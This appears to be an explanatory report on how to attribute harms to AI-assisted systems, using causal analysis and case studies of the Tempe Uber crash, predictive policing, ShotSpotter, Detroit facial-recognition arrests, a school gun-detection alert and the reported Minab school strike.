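The formula also assumes that each search has a fixed result with the tool and a fixed result without it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) drops this assumption and allows for chance. If the tool never lowers the risk in any search, but chance partly determines who is misidentified, the paper's bounds put PN between 0.6 and almost 1 in the police example. The upper bound is so high because a mistake that happens by chance in 4 of 10,000 searches would be very unlikely to happen again if officers could repeat the same search without the tool. When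 an AI system generates its answers partly at random, repeating the search with the tool might also avoid the mistake, so avoiding it in a single repeat without the tool is weak evidence that the tool caused it.

PN also describes a class of similar cases, and evidence about an event can place that event in a different class. For example, if the records show that the detective never opened the tool's results, the tool's average error rate no longer matters much.

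### Mapping the controls

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out a way to gather such evidence. Its accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Operators, software, managers and regulators all limit what can happen, and each needs feedback on whether those limits are working. Accidents happen when the controls together fail to keep the system safe.

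CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) applies this model to a past accident. The investigator identifies the hazard and maps everyone and everything that was supposed to control it. For each control, she asks what it should have done, what it did, and why. If a person made a poor decision, she asks why it seemed reasonable at the time. She also looks for problems between controls, such as information that would have shown a rule was failing but never reached a manager.

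*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, warns against "root cause seduction", the assumption that an accident has one root cause. Investigators who assume this usually blame operator error or a technical failure and overlook management. The organisation then fixes the symptom and has the same accident again.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings can be arranged as a CAST analysis.

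**Perception software.** The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

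Uber had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the crash completely. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

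Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but Uber designed its system to switch them off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails.

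**The company and the state.** About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second operator from its test cars. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had no safety division and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require a safety review before companies tested cars with an operator on board.

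The woman who died had crossed where signs prohibited it and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced the path with rocks.

### Replaying the crash with one change

A *replay* uses the records of an event to estimate what would have happened if one element had been different. The NTSB's report includes two such simulations and the agency's own estimate of what would have happened with an attentive operator.

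| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking switched on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the woman's movements, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking begins more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and there is no collision |
| Attentive operator | 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force |
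| Second operator, regular video checks or state review | No estimate |

The companies ran the first two simulations themselves, and Volvo's assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The result for Uber's later software is weaker evidence, because Uber changed the software after the crash, presumably with this scenario in mind.

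If these estimates are right, the disabled braking, the perception software and the operator's distraction were all but-for causes. Each has a probability of necessity close to 1, so the probabilities add up to far more than 100%, like the figures for smoking and asbestos. The woman would have survived with better perception software, and probably with an attentive operator, even if nothing else had changed.

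The last row has no estimate because a management decision is harder to simulate than a braking system. A second operator might have seen the woman, or told the first to put her phone away, or become complacent too. Replays can therefore bias an investigation towards the software and the last person to operate it, because these leave better records. CAST helps to correct this bias by requiring the investigator to examine managers and regulators as well, but a conclusion that a policy caused a particular death will usually be less certain.

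An investigator could have learned little about this crash from Uber's earlier safety record. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode across its test sites.

### Blaming the nearest human, or the machine

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. The but-for test gives no basis for this ranking. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but readers could easily take "probable cause" to mean the operator was mainly to blame.

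*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, despite having had limited control over it. An Observer newspaper column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to Uber's operator. These are selected cases, so they can't show how often people wrongly blame operators.

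The idea only partly fits Tempe. The operator could have braked at any time, and she was breaking a rule against using her phone. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so it had reason to suspect others were too.

Halpern describes separate measures of responsibility and blame. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor alone. In an 11–0 vote, five other votes would have to change before one voter could alter the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. The missed alert and the busy doctor each have a responsibility of 1/2, and the three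 but-for causes at Tempe each have a responsibility of 1.

A person's *degree of blame* is the responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. At Tempe, Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could hardly say that this danger was unforeseeable, because it trained its operators to expect such people and the operators met them routinely. Blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming the operator less, because their degrees of blame need not add up to 1.

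The opposite bias is to blame "AI error" and overlook the people who decided how to use the AI. The software failed to identify a pedestrian, but people at Uber had decided, for stated reasons, to add the one-second delay and disable the Volvo brakes. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Calling the late braking an AI error would hide the fact that the car was following its design. Similar disputes arise over mistaken arrests and the military strike on Minab, in Iran. In each case, investigators should ask who set the threshold, who chose the safeguards and who decided how much time people had to check the output.

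### Logs for replaying an event

The NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds at Tempe because Uber's system had recorded what it detected, how it classified each object and what it planned to do. Other records were missing. Volvo's safety module had recorded nothing about its driver-assistance systems because they were off. Uber kept records of video checks only when they found a violation, so nobody could tell how often supervisors had checked. To replay an event with one element changed, investigators need:

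- **Inputs:** the images, sensor readings or patient data exactly as the model received them, with the time of each.
- **Model and settings:** the software version, thresholds, instructions and any random seed (the number that lets a computer repeat a random process).
- **Outputs:** every score, alert and planned action, including those that the system suppressed or nobody saw.
- **Human actions:** what each person could see, when they saw it, what they did and any reason they gave.
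- **Process:** who was on duty, their workload, the rules in force, and any safeguard that someone had disabled, with the name of the person who approved it.
- **Oversight:** earlier warnings and all checks on staff, including those that found no problem.
- **Outcome:** what happened and when, and the same records for similar cases that ended safely.

Investigators also need synchronized clocks to establish the order of events. In the Tempe crash, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator grabbed the wheel.

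Investigators should first replay the event with nothing changed. If the replay doesn't reproduce what happened, they cannot trust it to show the effect of a change. If the system involves chance, they should run the replay many times with and without the change and compare how often the harm occurs.

Even with perfect logs, a replay becomes less certain after the point where the change would first have affected events. If the car had braked four seconds earlier, the woman might have stopped, hurried or turned back, and the recorded sensor data would no longer match the scene. Volvo partly addressed this problem by simulating 20 versions of her movements. For a ward alert or a police search, the investigator would have to estimate how a nurse or detective would have responded to a different output. Logs of similar cases can inform that estimate but cannot confirm it.

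## Policing: patrol time, recorded crime and mistaken arrests

Police help produce the statistics that people judge them by. A theft enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and every arrest is an officer's decision. A tool that sends officers somewhere new can therefore change recorded crime and arrests without changing how much crime there is. The Stanford ward alert raised the same problem, because staff decided who went to intensive care.

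Suppose thieves break into 100 cars a month in one district. Victims report 50 of the break-ins and patrols discover 5 more, so the police record 55. New software then sends extra patrols, which deter 10 break-ins. Of the remaining 90, victims report 45 and the patrols discover 15, so the police record 60. Recorded crime has risen by 9% although actual crime has fallen by 10%. If the software learns from recorded crime, it will rate the district as more dangerous and send even more patrols.

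Researchers can reduce this problem by counting crimes that police mostly learn about from victims, such as burglary and car theft. They still need a comparison group. R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a 2013 pilot in Atlanta in which crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that used forecasting software and rose in the zones without it. But if the police chose those two zones after a period of unusually high crime, crime there may have fallen because of regression to the mean rather than the software.

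### Forecasts and patrols

In *predictive policing*, a model forecasts where crimes are likely, and officers patrol those places. The patrols are part of the human process. Three American field experiments randomly varied either the forecasts or the patrols.

| Experiment | Forecast | Patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Algorithm or human analyst, chosen at random each day | The same instructions every day |
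| Shreveport | Statistical model or map of recent crimes, by district | Meant to be alike, but differed |
| Philadelphia | The same software in three groups of districts, none in the fourth | A different kind in each group |

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the Los Angeles experiment. Every day, an algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked the 150-metre squares where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the marked squares, using whatever tactics they liked.

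The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In one division, the algorithm's map squares captured 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1%, each measured on days when officers did not have that map. Like shadow mode in a hospital, these tests measure accuracy before anyone acts on the forecast.

The experiment is best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues derived that figure not from the random draw but by comparing each day's crime count with the number of minutes officers spent in the squares. On days with the algorithm's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that would be 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58.2 estimated if officers had never visited the squares. The figure therefore compares patrols using the algorithm's map with a hypothetical week without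 these patrols, not with a week using the analyst's map.

The patrol minutes were not assigned at random, either. Officers visited the squares between calls, so they would have had less time to patrol on days with more crime. High crime would then coincide with few patrol minutes even if the patrols deterred no one.

The random draw allows a fair comparison between the two maps. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had about 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These differences are tiny, but the experiment was too small to settle whether the algorithm's map prevented more crime. By the researchers' estimates, its advantage over the analyst's would be about 0.3 crimes per division per day, and chance could move the comparison by about 0.5 in either direction.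 The Los Angeles experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts, but weak evidence that it prevented more. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts, and three others sat on its advisory board.

RAND, an American research institute, evaluated a similar comparison in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three districts used maps from a statistical model that estimated the chance of a property crime on each block over the next month. Three matched districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols. RAND found no statistically significant difference in crime, though with only three districts on each side, the study would probably have detected only a large effect. Officers may also have learned little from the model, since its high-risk blocks hardly changed from month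 to month.

The patrols soon diverged because commanders never held the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep tactics uniform. In two of the districts using the model, officers in dedicated cars ignored routine calls and worked under their own sergeant. In the third, officers also answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Over the first four months, property crime fell by 35% in the first two districts relative to their controls but did not change significantly in the third. All three districts used the same model, so the process might explain the difference. But RAND noticed the difference only afterwards, and the drop occurred in just two districts. It also did not last as monthly patrol hours fell by more than 60%.

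### Four kinds of patrol in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested the patrols rather than the software. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. For each eight-hour shift, a program called HunchLab picked three squares in a district, each 500 feet across, slightly bigger than a city block. In the first group, officers heard about the squares at roll-call and paid attention to them when they could. The second group also had officers in a marked car who patrolled the squares and took no calls from elsewhere. The third had officers in an unmarked car instead, usually in plain clothes. The fourth had no access to the software and carried on as usual.

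The experiment ran for three months on property crime in the daytime, then for three months on violent crime in the evening. The researchers randomly divided the districts again for the second phase. Because officers had to drive around the squares to patrol them, the researchers counted crimes in the neighbouring squares too. The table compares each group with the districts that had no software.

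| Patrols | Property crime | 95% interval | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call information only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more | 56% more |
| Information and a marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more | 24% more |
| Information and an unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more | 4% more |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first row is close to a model effect under the old process, since officers learned the forecast and little else changed, and it shows no sign of a benefit. The difference between the second row and the first is a process effect with the model present. Property crime was about 38% lower with the marked car than with roll-call information alone, but the margin of error is again very wide.

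Thieves would plausibly avoid a visible police car, and property crime also seemed lower in the eight hours after the car had left. But the marked car did not appear to reduce violent crime, and with six comparisons, one could easily look promising by chance. The counts were also very small. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in the forecast areas in three months, so a 31% reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes across all five.

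Researchers rode along on 101 patrols to see what officers did. In the property phase, at least half of the cars they observed were in the target areas for only about three and a half hours of the shift. If an officer made an arrest or a car broke down, the district often had no replacement. Officers also suspected that local people had learned to recognise the unmarked cars. The software was also handicapped by having to choose three squares even in quiet districts and to vary its choices slightly. The developers added the variation because officers in another city had found returning to the same streets boring.

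The Philadelphia study had no group in which a marked car patrolled places picked by an analyst or taken from an old crime map. Such a car might have deterred just as many thieves, in which case the department would not need the software. The Los Angeles study compared two sources of forecasts but did not randomise the amount of patrol. A city could fill the gap by randomly assigning both the source of the map and the presence of a dedicated car, but crimes are so rare in areas this small that it would need many more districts or a much longer trial.

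### Chicago's list of people at risk

Some forecasts are about people instead of places. In March 2013, Chicago's police department gave its commanders a list of 426 people whom a model rated as likely homicide victims. The model counted how often the police had arrested a person alongside someone who was later killed, or alongside an associate of such a victim. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores and arrest records but whom the police had left off.

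The police had almost no process for using the model's output. Commanders received no instructions about what to do for people on the list, and most told their officers to make contact with them. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Even perfect protection would have prevented few deaths, because only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list.

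The one clear difference was in arrests. The odds of arrest for a shooting were 2.88 times as high for people on the list, although this estimate is based on nine arrests. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. If so, they were using a prediction about possible victims to find suspects, and the list increased arrests without changing who was firing guns. Another explanation is that police staff used their own intelligence to decide which high-scoring people to include, so the people they chose may have been more likely to shoot someone anyway. The arrest figures do not show which explanation is correct or whether the police arrested the right people.

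Homicides across the city did fall after the launch, by about 3.9 a month. To test whether the list was responsible, Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation with false launch dates from before the list existed. They found a fall of 4.2 a month using October 2012 and 6.3 using February 2013, so the list did not start the decline.

### Gunshot alerts and officers' time

Software can also redirect officers by reporting incidents that nobody has phoned in. ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to detect gunfire. An algorithm classifies and locates each bang, a reviewer at the company listens to the recording, and the alert goes through a police support centre to a dispatcher, who sends officers. Chicago gave every alert Priority 1, the same rank as a 911 call about a threat to someone's life.

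Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, examined what this did to people who called 911 about other emergencies. Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts received the sensors, in stages, between January 2017 and May 2018. A difference-in-differences comparison of Priority 1 calls suggests that:

- dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an available officer (23%);
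- officers arrived about two minutes later (13%);
- calls were 9% less likely to end in an arrest.

Only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so the last figure amounts to roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls. Police also took almost a minute longer to set out for medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for them before treating anyone.

The alerts could cause this delay even if the sensors were accurate, because investigating them takes up officers' time. The city had about 70 alerts a day, and three or four officers spent about 20 minutes on each, which used about 75 hours of officers' time a day. Officers spend that time whether the bang was a firework or a real shot by someone who has since run away. Delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as we would expect if a shortage of officers caused them.

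If a tenth of the alerts were false, a perfect sensor would save only about 7.5 of the 75 hours. A more sensitive sensor could make the delays worse by detecting more real gunfire, since by one estimate residents report only 12% of it. Two process changes could shorten the delays with the same sensors: dispatchers could give 911 calls priority over alerts that no caller has confirmed, or the city could hire more officers. Topper and Ferrazares tested neither change.

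The evidence on the sensors themselves is poor. The company advertises 97% accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has tested this figure independently. According to Vital City, officers in Kansas City were over 15% more likely to class a report of shots as unfounded in the area with sensors. Chicago's inspector general concluded in 2021 that alerts "rarely produce evidence of a gun-related crime", as The Washington Times (2024) reports. But finding no evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun. A city could measure accuracy directly by firing blanks at known places and times, without involving patrol officers.

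Benefits for victims are hard to find. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun-related arrests, the share of gun crimes that police solved, or the number of victims. In the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), the criminologist Eric Piza discusses a separate study of Chicago and Kansas City. That study found that police responded faster to gunfire and recovered more evidence, but that the system did not increase arrests or reduce gun crime.

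The estimate of slower responses has weaknesses. Chicago opened the support centres and installed the sensors an average of only 73 days apart, though adjusting for the centres left the result much the same. Arrival times are missing for about 45% of calls, but dispatch times are complete and also show a delay. A more serious problem is that the result did not hold up when the researchers dropped the ten districts that never had sensors. It therefore depends on the assumption of parallel trends between those districts and the others, which had more gun crime.

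### Switching the sensors off

Chicago shut the system down in September 2024, which provided a second test. If alerts had been delaying officers, responses should have sped up where the sensors had been. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that Priority 1 responses became 4.2 minutes faster in those areas, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Subtracting that improvement leaves roughly two minutes, close to Topper and Ferrazares's estimate of the delay after the sensors arrived.

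The mayor, who had ended the contract, welcomed the headline figure, while the chair of the council's public safety committee planned to challenge it, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has no published method and ignores the seasons. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is reasonable because areas with more violence may have busier summers. The findings from the launch and the shutdown agree, which makes a real delay more likely, but the second study provides too little evidence to confirm the size of the delay.

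Recorded response times depend partly on how officers log their arrivals. South Side Weekly obtained a police report in which officers reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls, based on arrival times the officers had logged. A study that used the location of police cars found a difference of about ten seconds. If officers log their arrival sooner for one kind of call than for another, the response will look faster even if it wasn't.

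Average response times also don't measure what happens when an alert goes wrong. Northeastern University describes a January night in Chicago when the sensors picked up what were probably fireworks. Officers arrived expecting a gunman. When they heard a loud bang, one of them fired towards a boy who had just set off a firecracker, but missed. The officers presumably would not have been there without the alert, but the one who fired still decided to shoot.

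### Two arrests in Detroit

Facial-recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of photographs and ranks the closest matches. Its role in a wrongful arrest is easier to trace than the effect of a patrol forecast, because the police leave written records. The arrest of Robert Williams, which Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020, went through five steps.

1. **Image.** In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The police had a poor-quality still from a security camera, showing a man in a baseball cap.
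2. **Match.** In March 2019 a state police examiner searched a database of 49 million photographs. The search produced an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The examiner's report warned that this was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.
3. **Line-up.** Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the video. She picked Williams.
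4. **Corroboration.** The police did not establish where Williams had been at the time or whether he owned clothes like the thief's. He later found a video that he had posted while driving home from work around the time of the theft.
5. **Warrant.** The police obtained a warrant on the strength of the match and the line-up. In January 2020 they arrested Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

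Without the search, Williams would almost certainly never have been a suspect, so the search's probability of necessity is close to 1. The same is true of the line-up, because the police needed something besides the match to get a warrant. A better algorithm might have helped, but only if the thief's photograph was in the database and the still showed enough of his face. A search that always returns its closest matches will return innocent people whenever the right person isn't in the database.

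In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Here too, a search using security footage produced an old photograph of her, and a witness picked it from a line-up. This time the witness was the victim and had seen the robbers, but the line-up was still unreliable because the software had selected Woodruff for looking like the woman in the footage. If only one photograph in 100,000 resembled an offender closely enough to fool a witness, a database of 49 million would still contain 490 such photographs, and the software is designed to find them.

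A rule that only eyewitnesses may view a line-up would have prevented the first arrest but not the second. Detroit accepted a stricter rule when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial-recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They must have independent evidence connecting the person to the crime before they hold a line-up.

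With the same software, images and database, this rule alone would probably have prevented both arrests if detectives had followed it. The police had no independent evidence against Williams, and Woodruff's visible pregnancy should have counted against her being the robber. But detectives might not have followed the rule, since those in the Williams case arrested him despite a written warning that the match was no basis for an arrest. A supervisor or prosecutor who refuses to forward a warrant request that lacks independent evidence would be a stronger safeguard than another warning.

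*Live* facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and alerts nearby officers if a face matches a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The false alerts are a measure of accuracy, but there is no figure for how many arrests would have happened without the cameras. The same officers would have made some arrests on an ordinary patrol, and other officers might have caught some of the wanted people a week later. To estimate the cameras' effect, the police could send the same number of officers to randomly chosen places and times with and without the cameras, then count how many people on the watchlist had been arrested anywhere in the city by the end of the following month. This count would avoid crediting the cameras with arrests they had only brought forward.

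### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible weapon. Armed police arrived, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

People had looked at the image before the police came. Omnilert said its review team had confirmed what appeared to be a gun and passed the image to the school district within seconds. The district's security staff then reviewed it, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal had also received the alert and, according to the district, did not realise that her colleagues had cancelled it. She told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

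Omnilert said afterwards that the system had worked as intended, and the district's superintendent similarly defended it, saying its purpose is to prompt a human check. The software did prompt a check and the security staff carried it out, but the check did not control what happened next. That outcome would not have occurred without both the false detection and the missed cancellation.

The two causes call for different remedies. A more accurate model would produce fewer such alerts, but its remaining mistakes could still reach the police by the same route. The district could instead keep the same software and send alerts to principals only after its security staff had reviewed them. With that rule in place on 20 October, the principal would have had no alert to report. The review would, however, delay the response to a real gun by however long it took.

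## Military targeting: databases, tempo and review staff

In Baltimore County, security staff caught the software's mistake, but their correction did not reach everyone who had seen the alert. Armed forces put more checks between a suspected target and an attack, and corrections can get lost there too. In simplified form, the *targeting chain* has six steps:

1. **Database entry.** An analyst records what a building is and who uses it.
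2. **Nomination.** Staff propose the building as a target, sometimes years before any war.
3. **Validation.** Staff confirm that the record is current and that the building is a lawful target. They also check it against a *no-strike list* of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals.
4. **Civilian-harm estimate.** Staff estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure.
5. **Approval.** A commander decides whether to attack. Higher expected harm usually requires a more senior commander.
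6. **Strike.** Forces attack, and analysts then assess what they hit.

An error at the first step can go uncorrected through all the later ones, because the staff at those steps often start from the same record. If the database lists a school as a naval barracks, the civilian-harm estimate will not include any children.

The main American AI system for targeting came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its two main parts, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), are a set of computer-vision models that detect objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite images, and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The platform combines radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's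 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can also plan strikes in the platform by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Maven can affect most of the steps between a target's nomination and its approval. Much of Maven is workflow software, so switching it off would change the human process as well as the model's output. To measure the model's effect, an evaluator would have to leave the platform running and hide only the model's recommendations.

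### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Associated Press reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

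A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, according to press reports on 11 March. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from a week earlier that officials would hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. There was no sign of its release in the weeks after the vote.

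A second source of evidence is missing. After a notable strike, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third stage of a damage assessment. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen found that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One US official told him the internal investigation was meant to replace it. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

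Most of what we know about the decisions behind the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame commanders, analysts or software. The satellite images are stronger evidence, because outsiders can check them.

### An old record and a lost correction

The school building was once part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch. Reuters found, according to Air Force Times, that the school also had a website and was active on social media. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

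The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Its age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because images from about 2019 should have shown the walls, the entrances and the pitch. Perhaps nobody examined the images closely, or someone did but trusted the database's label more than the picture.

One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. A US official gave the AP a similar account and said the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Several news organisations have reported that the analyst's correction was lost, so this is one of the better-supported claims, though the reports may rely on some of the same sources.

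The evidence that commanders ignored warnings is weaker. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report based on three unnamed sources. They said that the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

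### Fewer reviewers and more targets

In 2022, the Pentagon launched a strategy to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the strategy in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told ProPublica that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

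These cuts may have affected the database as well as the final review. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the AP that shrinking the office stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He said staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, compared with an average of about 340 a day over the first 38 days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

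Whether reviewers can check every target depends on both staffing and tempo. Suppose each target takes one reviewer half an hour. Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, which is five days for ten people working ten hours a day, or fifty days for one person. The team of ten could have reviewed every target if commanders had sent them the list a week before the war, but not if they had sent it the night before.

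### What is known about AI's part

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven's role in this strike is less certain. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

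Some of those staff had also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports these findings from Bloomberg. Its headline goes too far, because the investigators reportedly described over-reliance on AI as one of several failures, alongside poor intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

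Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Their claim and Bloomberg's report could both be true if staff had nominated the site years earlier and Maven only moved it from a long list to a short one. Accounts of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets.

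CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's describe staff who expected a warning from Maven and did not get one. Both accounts could be right if the warnings appeared in one system but did not carry over to the list in another. Then linking the two systems might have helped more than a better model. But a link would not have helped if the same people saw the warnings and approved the site anyway.

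### Four counterfactuals

Each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest as it reportedly was.

| Change | Would the school have escaped the strike? |
|---|---|
| No AI | Unknown |
| A corrected database record | Very probably |
| A full review staff | Plausible, but not established |
| A slower tempo | Plausible, but not established |

The record would have been just as wrong without AI, and planners have made similar mistakes without it. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. The databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's new address. But a wrong record causes harm only if someone acts on it, and without Maven planners might not have reached the Minab site on the first day.

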